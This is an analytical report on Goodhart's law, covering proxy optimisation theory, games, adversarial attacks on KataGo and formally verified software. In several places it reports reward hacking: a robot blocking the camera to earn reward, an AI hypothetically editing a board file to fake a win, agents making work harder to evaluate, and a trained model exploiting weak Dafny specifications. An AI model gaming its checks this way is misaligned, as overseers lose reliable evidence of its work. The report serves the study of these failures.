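In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises towards its limit.

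| Outcome | Correlation between measure and goal among top scorers | Average goal value among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

This use of "strong" is more extreme than El-Mhamdi's earlier one with Hoang, where a negative correlation among the top scorers was enough.

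In the benign case, the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error. Raising the threshold keeps bringing in better candidates, even though the correlation between score and goal vanishes among the top scorers. It vanishes because scores above a very high threshold bunch together just over it, so the small differences between them carry almost no information about the goal. Someone who looked only at this correlation would wrongly conclude that the measure had stopped working.

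Majka and El-Mhamdi also calculate how fast the goal improves. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, each extra point of threshold eventually adds (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points to the goal. With equal variances and no covariance, the goal gains half a point, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's model. The condition that the goal varies more than the error keeps the fraction positive. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative even without heavy tails. For example, a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2 give −1/6, so the goal loses one point for every six points of threshold.

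An evaluator can also be right on average about candidates of every quality and still fail. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normally distributed, and the evaluator misjudges only middling candidates, those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors on them are normally distributed with a mean of zero. As the score required for selection rises, the selected group comes to consist almost entirely of middling candidates whom the evaluator overrated. The paper gives the limit of their average quality as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better middling candidates need smaller errors to pass, but either way the average stops improving. With normally distributed errors that were independent of quality, it would keep improving without limit.

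When the error depends on the goal, stronger selection can make the outcome worse rather than merely stop improving it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same variance and a mean of zero at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. The highest scores then come disproportionately from very bad candidates, and the average value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, where larger errors go with lower goal values, the goal falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the rule that light tails are safer also requires independence.

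Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from the trained reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which ought to be reassuring. Dependence may also explain why other researchers have still seen hard optimisation against such models reduce true quality.

### Why a learning agent can improve and then decline

A learning agent starts with one policy and changes it step by step, rather than selecting from a pool of candidates. A geometric argument shows how this can first help and then harm. A discussion under *Constructing Goodhart* contains a simple version, in which someone wants to make x + y as large as possible, subject to x² + y² being at most 2, and uses x as the proxy. They start at x = 0, y = 1, where the true value is 1. They can increase x without reducing y until x = 1, y = 1, where the true value is 2, the best possible. This point is on the boundary, so increasing x further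 requires reducing y. The proxy reaches its maximum at x = √2, y = 0, where the true value is only about 1.41.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that something similar happens in the setting that Skalse and colleagues study. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training pushes the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between proxy and goal is less than 90 degrees, both improve until the policy reaches a face. The policy must then move along the face, which may lead it away from the goal. A smaller angle makes this less likely, and at an angle of zero the two reward functions rank all policies alike.

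They tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn pairs of reward functions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Almost all of these proxies must have been hackable, yet most did not cause this pattern, which supports the caveat about hackability. The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence about proxies that people design.

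The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training if the angle between proxy and goal is known to be at most θ. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times its gain in the direction of fastest increase. In the example with x and y, the angle is 45 degrees, and the rule stops at x = 1, y = 1. But if the person had wanted only x, they would lose about 0.41 out of a possible 1.41 by stopping there. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A smaller θ allows training to go further. When θ is zero, training never stops while the proxy can still improve, which is the basic condition again.

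### Coverage, exactness and integrity

The basic condition doesn't specify what to look for in a particular measure, but one can derive more practical requirements from the ways it could fail. Suppose an optimiser can reach two policies, and the one with the higher score is worse by the goal. The fault may lie in how the score was defined, in how a program or person computes it, or in what the optimiser did to that computation. This derivation is original to this report, although each part has precedents in the literature.

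*Coverage* means that the measure accounts for everything the person setting the task cares about, including the effects of pursuing the measure. *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with the story of Soviet nail factories that had to make as many nails as possible. The number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to install, because in the example machines affect the value of the output only through that number. It is a bad guide to the shape of the mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but less useful ones. In general, a proxy works if every path from the optimiser's choices to the goal passes through it. When there are other paths, an optimiser may sacrifice whatever lies on them, and under some assumptions the loss can be arbitrarily large.

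A measure must also give the right weight to what it includes. The margin of victory shows whether the player won, so in a sense it omits nothing that the player in the first example cared about. It fails because it counts a 40-point win as forty times better than a 1-point win. Where outcomes are uncertain, a measure that includes everything but misstates how much better one outcome is than another doesn't satisfy coverage.

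*Exactness* means that the computed score equals the defined score on every reachable outcome. The results on random error show that small errors can be harmless if they are independent of the goal and light-tailed, but the measure's ordinary performance may not reveal whether they are. If the score is exact on every outcome, nobody needs to check. Exactness is easier to achieve for a single outcome than for a policy. A referee can be certain who won a game, but an estimate of a player's chance of winning from 100 games will typically be off by up to 5 percentage points through luck alone. An optimiser that compares thousands of players on such estimates is again selecting partly for luck.

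*Integrity* means that the optimiser can change the score only by changing the thing being scored. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so the model that assigned its reward gave it a higher score even though the object hadn't moved.

Strictly speaking, integrity is part of exactness, because a score that the optimiser has tampered with no longer equals the defined one. Skalse and colleagues similarly regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and they note that a reward function could in principle penalise it. Treating integrity separately is still useful in practice, because one can check exactness by studying the scoring program, but integrity also depends on what the optimiser can do. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws a related distinction between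 two regimes. In the Goodhart regime, the evaluation is fixed, and the agent shifts effort from things the evaluation misses to things it covers. Better evaluation can help. In the Campbell regime, the agent spends some of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. The paper offers its claims about this second regime only as conjectures.

Together, the three requirements are sufficient. If the defined score ranks policies as the goal does, the computed score matches the defined one, and the optimiser can't interfere with the computation, a higher score always means a better policy. Not all three are necessary, since a measure with independent, light-tailed errors can be worth optimising without limit even though it isn't exact. Coverage and integrity can lapse later, even if the measure doesn't change, when a stronger optimiser finds a new way to affect the goal or the scoring program.

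## Game outcomes: success defined by rules

A win at chess seems to satisfy coverage because the player wants to win, exactness because a short program can determine who has won, and integrity because moving pieces is the only way to affect the result. Each of these claims needs some qualification.

### Why reaching the goal isn't enough

The philosopher Bernard Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, sums up a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He builds his definition on the difference between three goals a runner in a race might have: to take part, to win, and to cross the finish line ahead of the others. The last is the *pre-lusory goal* (from the Latin *ludus*, game), a state of affairs that anyone can describe without mentioning the game. *Constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of achieving it, such as cutting across the infield. The players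 must also have the *lusory attitude*, which means they accept the rules just so the activity can take place.

Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* applies the definition to golf and mountaineering. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but may not carry it there, and a climber wants to stand on the summit but may not take a helicopter. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, because he would gladly drop the restriction.

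On this account, the final position alone doesn't determine who has won. In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) notes that a boxer who shoots his opponent through the head leaves him down for the count of ten but doesn't win the match. Similarly, a poker player who ends the evening richer only because somebody at the table repaid him a hundred dollars hasn't won that money at poker.

Even in a game, a score that depends only on the final state is a proxy. A camera on the finish line records who crossed first, so a runner could do better on that measure by taking a short cut. The measure that constitutes winning has to cover the whole course of play. Chess software usually achieves this by refusing illegal moves, so every checkmate it records was reached legally. But an AI model that edits the file where the software stores the board can produce a checkmate position without winning.

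Suits adds that someone who cheats at poker to get the pot has changed his goal from winning to gaining money. His cheating is therefore no evidence that a win under the rules is a bad measure of success at the game. But defining winning by the rules doesn't prevent cheating, and a program that learns from the scores in a results file will maximise those scores, whether or not they match what happened in the games.

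Some rules attach a fixed penalty to an action instead of forbidding it. In hockey, committing a foul and accepting the penalty can be good tactics. Suits treats these penalties as extensions of the constitutive rules, so a team that fouls deliberately can still win, and the result still measures the team's success. But if a league introduced the penalty to reduce fouls, it is an ordinary incentive and may be too small to deter them.

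Chess fits the definition less neatly than running does. A king is in checkmate when it is under attack and no legal move can save it, so nobody can describe checkmate without mentioning the rules. The case for treating a win as constitutive is still at least as strong, and arguably stronger, because there is no independent fact about the world that the result could misrepresent.

Suits regarded judged sports such as diving as performances and not games. Hurka (2015), in *On Judged Sports*, argues that they are both, and that a diver's pre-lusory goal is to dive beautifully. If so, the judges' marks are only evidence of success, because judges can be wrong about beauty. The marks define success only if the diver's sole aim is to win the medal.

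Even when a game has an exact result, players may want something other than a win. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) rejects Suits's definition as a complete account of games and distinguishes *achievement play*, where the player wants to win, from *striving play*, where the player takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. He plays racquetball with his spouse for health and enjoyment. If a professional offered lessons to him alone, he could sensibly refuse, because winning every game would spoil them. He tries to win during a match, but maximising his wins over a year would leave him worse off.

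### Playing perfectly

Some games show what happens when a player who does want to win optimises as far as possible. Researchers have *solved* several games, meaning they have worked out the result when neither side makes a mistake. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers is a draw. Their computers had been working on the problem almost continuously since 1989.

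They worked partly backwards from the end of the game. A position with only one piece is a win for the side that owns the piece. From there, a program can classify positions with two pieces, then three, and so on. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise drawn. They classified all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer this way.

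A second program searched forwards from the opening until it reached positions in this database. To prove that Black can avoid losing, it had to consider every move by White but only one adequate reply by Black. If each position offers 10 moves, looking six moves ahead produces a million lines of play, but considering only one reply by Black reduces this to about a thousand in the best case. The whole proof took roughly 10¹⁴ position searches, in a game with 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

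*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), a preprint, reports that Othello is also a draw with perfect play. The game has about 10²⁸ possible positions, and the player with more stones at the end wins. Takizawa modified an existing Othello program, Edax, to solve positions with 36 empty squares. For many of them, the program eventually checked only whether the final difference in stones would be positive, zero or negative. A proof about who wins doesn't need the size of the margin, which the program in the earlier example was trying to increase when it gambled away a certain win.

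Both projects produced programs that never lose, and even their perfect play is what someone who wants to avoid losing would want. The remaining doubt is whether the computations were correct, since a bug or a faulty memory chip could have corrupted them. Takizawa used error-correcting memory. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency, and they argue that a single wrong value 40 moves deep would be extremely unlikely to change the result for the opening position. Others independently verified some of their results.

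However, a program that never loses may not win as often as it could. Schaeffer and colleagues and Takizawa solved their games *weakly*: they found the result and a strategy for achieving it from the opening position. If one side makes a losing mistake, the checkers proof may not show how to win from there. Suppose a perfect program beats club players in 40 games out of 100 and draws the other 60, while a riskier program wins 80 and loses 20. Counting a draw as half a win, the perfect program scores 70 points and the riskier one 80. Although each game has an exact result, which program is better depends on whether one wants a guarantee of never losing or a high score against the opponents one is likely to meet.

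### Exact results and learned estimates

Chess and Go have so far been too large to solve in this way, so the strongest programs rely on estimates. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that starts with the rules and learns by playing against itself. At the end of each game, AlphaZero applies the rules to the final position to get an exact score, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

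AlphaZero also has to choose moves long before the game ends, so it uses a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and a number v, its estimate of z. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² and to bring its move probabilities closer to the choices made by a search. If the player to move wins 70% of the games that pass through some position and loses the rest, the value of v with the smallest average squared error is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

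The search, called *Monte Carlo tree search*, explores possible continuations one at a time. It favours moves that have led to high estimates, but also tries likely moves that it has rarely explored. When a continuation reaches the end of the game, the rules determine its value. Most continuations stop much earlier, and the program uses v instead. A solver for checkers or Othello follows every relevant line until it reaches a proven result, whereas AlphaZero mixes a few exact results with many estimates.

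With this method, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, and lost none, although Stockfish examined nearly a thousand times as many positions per second. But the estimate v predicts the result of games in which AlphaZero plays both sides, which can differ from the exact outcome. If a move has a refutation that neither side ever finds, the move will keep looking good in these games, and v will be a bad guide to the position even though it predicts self-play accurately.

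The rules don't specify how much better a win is than a draw, so whoever assigns numbers to the outcomes also has to choose how far apart to space them. This raises the same problem with chance as in the previous section. If the three outcomes are equally spaced, a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing, but a player who must win the last round to take the tournament should prefer the gamble.

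KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns in a similar way. Wu (2019) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that a whole game supplies only one noisy, binary result to learn from. KataGo therefore also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. This makes it easier to find where a lost game went wrong, and it helped KataGo overtake an earlier superhuman program with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu also gives the program some incentive to win by a larger margin. During training, a new version replaces the current network only if it wins at least 100 of 200 games against it. The rules decide each game exactly, but the test involves only one opponent.

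### The attacks on KataGo

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found that KataGo loses to opponents who are bad at Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs called adversaries solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo's strongest network. An adversary could get the network's evaluation of any position but had no access to the network's weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

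The *pass-adversary* won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary takes a small territory in one corner and leaves stones scattered through the area that KataGo controls. KataGo then passes, as if the game were settled, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game.

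The adversary wins because of how Tromp–Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go, score the board. Each player scores 1 for each of their stones and for each empty point that connects only to their stones. If White surrounds a region of 20 points containing one hopeless black stone and 19 connected empty points, human players would normally agree to remove the stone, and White would score 20. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, unless White captures the stone before passing, the 19 empty points count for nobody and Black scores 1 for the stone.

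KataGo had won these games by the conventions of human play, but Wang and colleagues used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which its developer, Wu, had trained and configured it to use. Wu had modified those rules only slightly for training, so that players needn't capture stones inside provably safe territory. The attack matters less to someone who cares only about Go as people play it, because for them a Tromp–Taylor result only indicates who won.

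The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until all its remaining legal moves lay inside its own provably safe territory. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But when they repeated the training, they obtained a *cyclic-adversary*, which leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This capture is large enough to decide the game however the rules treat dead stones at the end.

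More search didn't solve the problem. The cyclic-adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo explored 4,096 continuations (or *visits*) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of games, though only 50 were played. The attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, far more than the first attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

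In December 2022, KataGo's training run began to include positions from the cyclic attack, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against a KataGo network from May 2023 at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was to train later KataGo networks on many more attack positions. The second was to have the defender and the attacker take turns to improve over nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. New adversaries beat all three defences. One used a new "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

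The defences helped somewhat, especially when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a new cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | No search | Pass | 99.9% | Wang and colleagues |
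| 2022 network with passing defence | 4,096 | Cyclic | 95.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network | 10 million | Cyclic | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 network | 4,096 | Cyclic, after more training | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 network | 512 | Gift | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023 network | 65,536 | New cyclic | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| May 2024 network | 65,536 | New cyclic | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
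| Network after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | New cyclic | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

There may be fewer kinds of attack than there are adversaries. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that the attack on the vision transformer still depends on a ring of stones, as does another that beat the network from the nine rounds. This makes the defences look worse in one respect, because a human beginner can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation.

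### What failed, and what didn't

The adversaries won by legal moves and did nothing comparable to running across the infield. The outcome of each game was still an exact measure of who had won it, so these results are not evidence that winning at Go fails as a measure under optimisation.

KataGo's estimate of the outcome did fail. In games against the cyclic-adversary, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The estimate is an ordinary proxy, and the adversary was selecting for positions where it was wrong. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both copies misjudge. More search helps because it replaces some of the estimates with estimates of later positions, where mistakes are easier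 to see.

In Go, at least, the game eventually ends and is scored by the rules, whatever the estimate was. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the attacks, considers AI systems that learn from the ratings of a "helper" AI. If such a system exploits weaknesses in the helper, there is no final count to correct the helper's ratings.

If the goal is to play Go well, the adversaries are the clearest example of divergence in these experiments. Training raised their win rate against one opponent, KataGo, to nearly 100%, yet they lost to human amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily. This can happen because winning isn't transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors but loses to one who always chooses paper. Win rate against a fixed opponent is therefore only a proxy for skill, even though each game has an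 exact result.

A better measure would cover all possible opponents. Game theorists define a player's *exploitability* as how much more the best possible opponent can score against it than against a perfect player. If two perfect Go players played each colour equally often and could never draw, each would win half the games. If an opponent won 95.7% of games against a program under those conditions, the program's exploitability would be at least 45.7 percentage points. The perfect checkers program has an exploitability of zero.

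Exploitability is exactly the right measure for someone who wants a program that nobody can beat, but nobody can compute it for Go. A successful attack only gives a lower bound on it. If researchers find no attack, the program may be sound or they may not have searched hard enough. Tseng and colleagues repeatedly found that a defended program looked safe until they trained another adversary. A judgement that a program plays well is therefore not as exact as the result of a single game, unless someone has solved the game.

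### Contests inside larger contests

When a match is part of a tournament, losing it can be the best way to succeed in the tournament. At the 2012 London Olympics, the group stage of the women's doubles in badminton determined who would meet whom in the knockout rounds. Several pairs had already qualified and expected an easier draw if they lost their last group match. In two matches both sides tried to lose, hitting serves into the net and shots out of court. The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs for not trying to win.

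The rules of a 1994 football match gave one team a reason to score an own goal. Barbados had to beat Grenada by two goals to reach the finals of the Caribbean Cup. If the match was level after 90 minutes, it would go to extra time, where the first goal would win it and count as two. Barbados led 2–1 with a few minutes left, which wasn't enough, so its players deliberately scored an own goal. At 2–2, they could expect another half hour in which a single goal would give them the margin they needed. Grenada would now qualify by winning or by losing by one goal, so its players tried to score at either end while Barbados defended both. The match went to extra time, where Barbados scored and qualified.

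The score was exact throughout and visible to every player. The fault was in how match results counted towards the tournament. For most of the 90 minutes, another goal for Barbados improved its chances of qualifying. This stopped being true only when time was short and the lead was exactly one goal. A tournament organiser who checked the rules against ordinary matches could easily have missed this, just as someone who tests a proxy on ordinary candidates can miss the point where it fails.

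Organisers can try to arrange a tournament so that a better result in a match never hurts a team. They can also require players to do their best, as badminton did, but then officials have to decide who is trying, which they can't determine from the score. The tournament then depends partly on an indicative measure, and players who want to lose have a reason to fake effort more convincingly.

Players also have concerns beyond the game. Suits imagines a racing driver who sees a child crawl onto the track. He can avoid the child only by leaving the track, which would disqualify him, and he drives on because nothing matters more to him than the race. Suits insists that this man is still playing the game wholeheartedly. If he finishes first, he has won, and the result measures that exactly, but it measures everything a player cares about only if the player cares about nothing except winning.

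## Formally verified proofs and programs: what the checker guarantees

A formal proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases, such as "this program sorts every list correctly". For someone who wants exactly that claim established, acceptance by a proof checker constitutes success. In Go, by contrast, the rules determine who won a finished game, but no number of games can prove that a program beats every possible opponent.

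### How a proof checker works

A proof checker takes a candidate proof and a statement written in a formal language, in which each sentence has exactly one meaning. The proof is a series of steps, each labelled with the rule of inference meant to justify it. The checker goes through the steps in order and checks whether the rule permits each one, given the axioms (the logic's starting assumptions) and the earlier steps. It accepts the proof if every step passes and the last one is the statement itself, and rejects it otherwise.

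An even number is twice some whole number. A proof that n + 2 is even whenever n is even starts by assuming n = 2k for some whole number k. Then n + 2 = 2k + 2 = 2(k + 1), and since k + 1 is a whole number, n + 2 is even. If the proof had 2(k + 2) in place of 2(k + 1), no rule would permit that step, and the checker would reject the whole proof. The result of the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether the theorem was worth proving.

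Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle check proofs with a small program called the *kernel*. The rest of the software, including search tools and libraries, helps people and AI models build proofs, but only the kernel can accept a theorem as proved. A bug in a search tool therefore usually causes a failed proof rather than a false theorem.

Proving something about a program requires a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do. It usually has *preconditions*, which the input must satisfy, and *postconditions*, which the output must satisfy if the preconditions hold. In languages such as Dafny, programmers write these next to the code. An automatic verifier turns the code and specification into *proof obligations*, logical claims that together imply the program meets its specification, and passes them to a solver. If the program reads the tenth item of a list, for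 example, one obligation is that the list has at least ten items. The solver often needs hints, such as a *loop invariant*, a fact that remains true each time a loop repeats. This approach automates more of the work, but users must trust the verifier's translation code and the solver, both much larger than a typical kernel.

### Searching for a proof that doesn't exist

A sound kernel accepts only correct proofs. If the axioms are true and every rule derives only true statements from true ones, then each line of an accepted proof is true, including the last. When a statement has no proof, every candidate contains at least one faulty step, so a sound kernel rejects them all, however strong the search that produced them.

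Even a small error rate would change this. Suppose a grader has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly passing each bad candidate. The chance that at least one of N bad candidates passes is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ, which is negligible for one candidate, about 63% for a million, and over 99.99% for ten million. If the error rate is zero, the chance is zero for every N.

Rejection is much less informative than acceptance. A true statement may have a proof that nobody has found, and Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A checker can therefore reject good candidates, but this doesn't cause it to accept bad ones.

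Testing gives no comparable guarantee, because a test suite runs the program on only some of its possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A program could pass a suite of a thousand tests by storing the expected answers and returning zero for every other input.

Even when nobody is trying to cheat, a fixed test suite can miss many bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed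 on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

Developers often judge a test suite by how much of the code it runs. When Yang and colleagues added random programs to the existing test suites of GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, the share of code that ran hardly increased, even though the random programs had exposed bugs that the suites missed. A line of code can work on one input and fail on another, so running it once is weak evidence that it is correct.

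### Specifying a sort

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and will use any program that a sound verifier accepts. Their specification requires only that no number in the output comes before a smaller one. An empty list has no numbers that could be out of order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and the verifier correctly accepts it.

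A specification for sorting works if it requires the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input, so that each number appears exactly as often in one as in the other. For any list of numbers, only one output meets both requirements, so anything an accepted program returns is the correctly sorted list, however hard a search optimises for acceptance. Weaker specifications don't guarantee this. If the output only has to be in order and as long as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If it must also contain the same values as the input, a program can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3.

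A specification for sorting must require the output to be a sorted permutation of the input as it was at the start. If "the input" means the list as it stands when the program finishes, a program could delete everything in it and return an empty list, which is a permutation of what remains. If the items are records instead of plain numbers, the specification can also allow more than one output. A program that sorts payments by date could list two payments from the same day in either order, and the user may care which came first.

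The specification also doesn't limit running time or memory. A program could try every possible order of the list until it found the right one. With 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion per second this could take 77 years. The specification doesn't forbid copying the list to a public file either. Even without such a copy, the program might take longer on some lists, and anyone who can time it could learn something about the data.

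One can add a clause for each of these, but someone has to think of it first. Suppose the user adds only a reward for speed, and the search looks for the fastest program that the verifier accepts. That program will still sort correctly, because the verifier would reject it otherwise, but it may use enormous amounts of memory to save a millisecond.

Sorting is also unusually easy to specify. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis, gives a harder example from research mathematics, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a recent theorem in Lean. Expert mathematicians took a month just to translate the statement of its key intermediate theorem. If they had mistranslated it, the kernel could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

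### What a verified system still assumes

A correct specification doesn't protect against faults in the checker or the software around it, or against hardware that behaves differently from the proof's model of it. A well-documented example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved in Isabelle that its C code behaves as specified. This kind of kernel is the part of an operating system that controls how other programs use memory and hardware, and is unrelated to a proof kernel.

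seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the result depends. Some concern code that the proof doesn't cover, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that run while the system starts. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as its formal model predicts, so it doesn't apply if a cosmic ray changes a value in memory. Devices that can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, must be absent or well behaved, because otherwise they could overwrite the kernel.

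A separate confidentiality proof shows that seL4 doesn't leak secrets through the channels in the proof's model. The developers know that this model omits some real channels, including timing, which is also how secrets leak in the sorting example. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't state that secrets never leak. seL4's overview of its proofs acknowledges that users may expect things of the kernel that none of the proved properties capture.

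seL4 considers faults in the proof itself much less likely than failed assumptions about the rest of the system. Isabelle's design keeps the amount of trusted code small, and a separate small program can recheck its proofs. The developers also assume that the underlying logic is consistent. If it weren't, mathematics in general would be in trouble.

They have also removed the need to assume that the compiler is correct, for users who choose the right settings on some processor types. Automatic tools now verify that the compiled binary matches the C code. This matters because a proof about C code is of limited use if the compiler mistranslates the code, and the results from Csmith show that this is a realistic worry. Two of the tools offer less assurance than Isabelle, but the developers regard the combined standard as very high.

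### Bugs in verified software

The CompCert compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. When Yang and colleagues tested it along with other compilers, they found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the stage that first reads the program, which the proof didn't then cover. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore produce instructions that don't exist, though the next tool in the chain caught these errors.

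Csmith was designed mainly to find bugs in a compiler's middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster. It found such bugs in every compiler tested except CompCert, where about six CPU-years of testing found none. The search was incomplete because Csmith didn't generate programs with recursion or floating-point numbers, among other features. The result is still strong evidence that proof removed the kind of error it was meant to remove.

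*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Each server follows a protocol, a set of rules for staying in agreement even when machines crash or messages go missing. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the implementation of the protocols.

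Eleven of the 16 bugs were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. In Chapar, the verified part assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code sent messages in a way that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could make an old value overwrite a newer one. Verdi erased its previous saved copy of the data before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash in between could lose data. In another case, a server crashed when another fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory. The proof hadn't considered the function's memory use.

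Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't regard the feature as part of the property they had set out to prove. The other bug was in an example program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that a photo had arrived, but it checked a condition that was always true.

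The other three bugs were in verification tools, and two of them could make the tools pass incorrect programs. One occurred when software libraries were incompatible, and the other when the operating system interrupted the process. Fonseca and colleagues didn't look for bugs in the core verifiers, so their study doesn't show how reliable those are.

They also turned the seven-line experiment into a general method. Their tool disables parts of a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. In the sorting example, replacing the program with one that returns an empty list would reveal the missing clause. But the method can only find omissions that correspond to something the program already does, so it wouldn't reveal a missing clause about running time if every version of the program was slow.

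### Training on weak specifications

The programmers who built these systems weren't looking for gaps to exploit, but training an AI model on a verifier's verdict reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including programs that exploit a gap.

Tan trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write Dafny programs. Each task was a programming exercise with an English description and a formal specification. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for evaluation. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it changed the specification or used a known way to switch off verification.

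The average reward on the evaluation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Allowing for partial credit, this means between 53% and 58% of the programs passed verification. Tan then read the outputs for five of the evaluation tasks and found that some of the improvement came from weak specifications. One exercise was to solve a packing problem, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The trained model returned 0, which Dafny correctly verified.

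In another exercise, which asked for a program to calculate the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. The program is correct, so it would serve someone who needs to calculate the area. But Tan wanted to know whether the model could write the algorithm itself, and a verified program is not conclusive evidence that it could.

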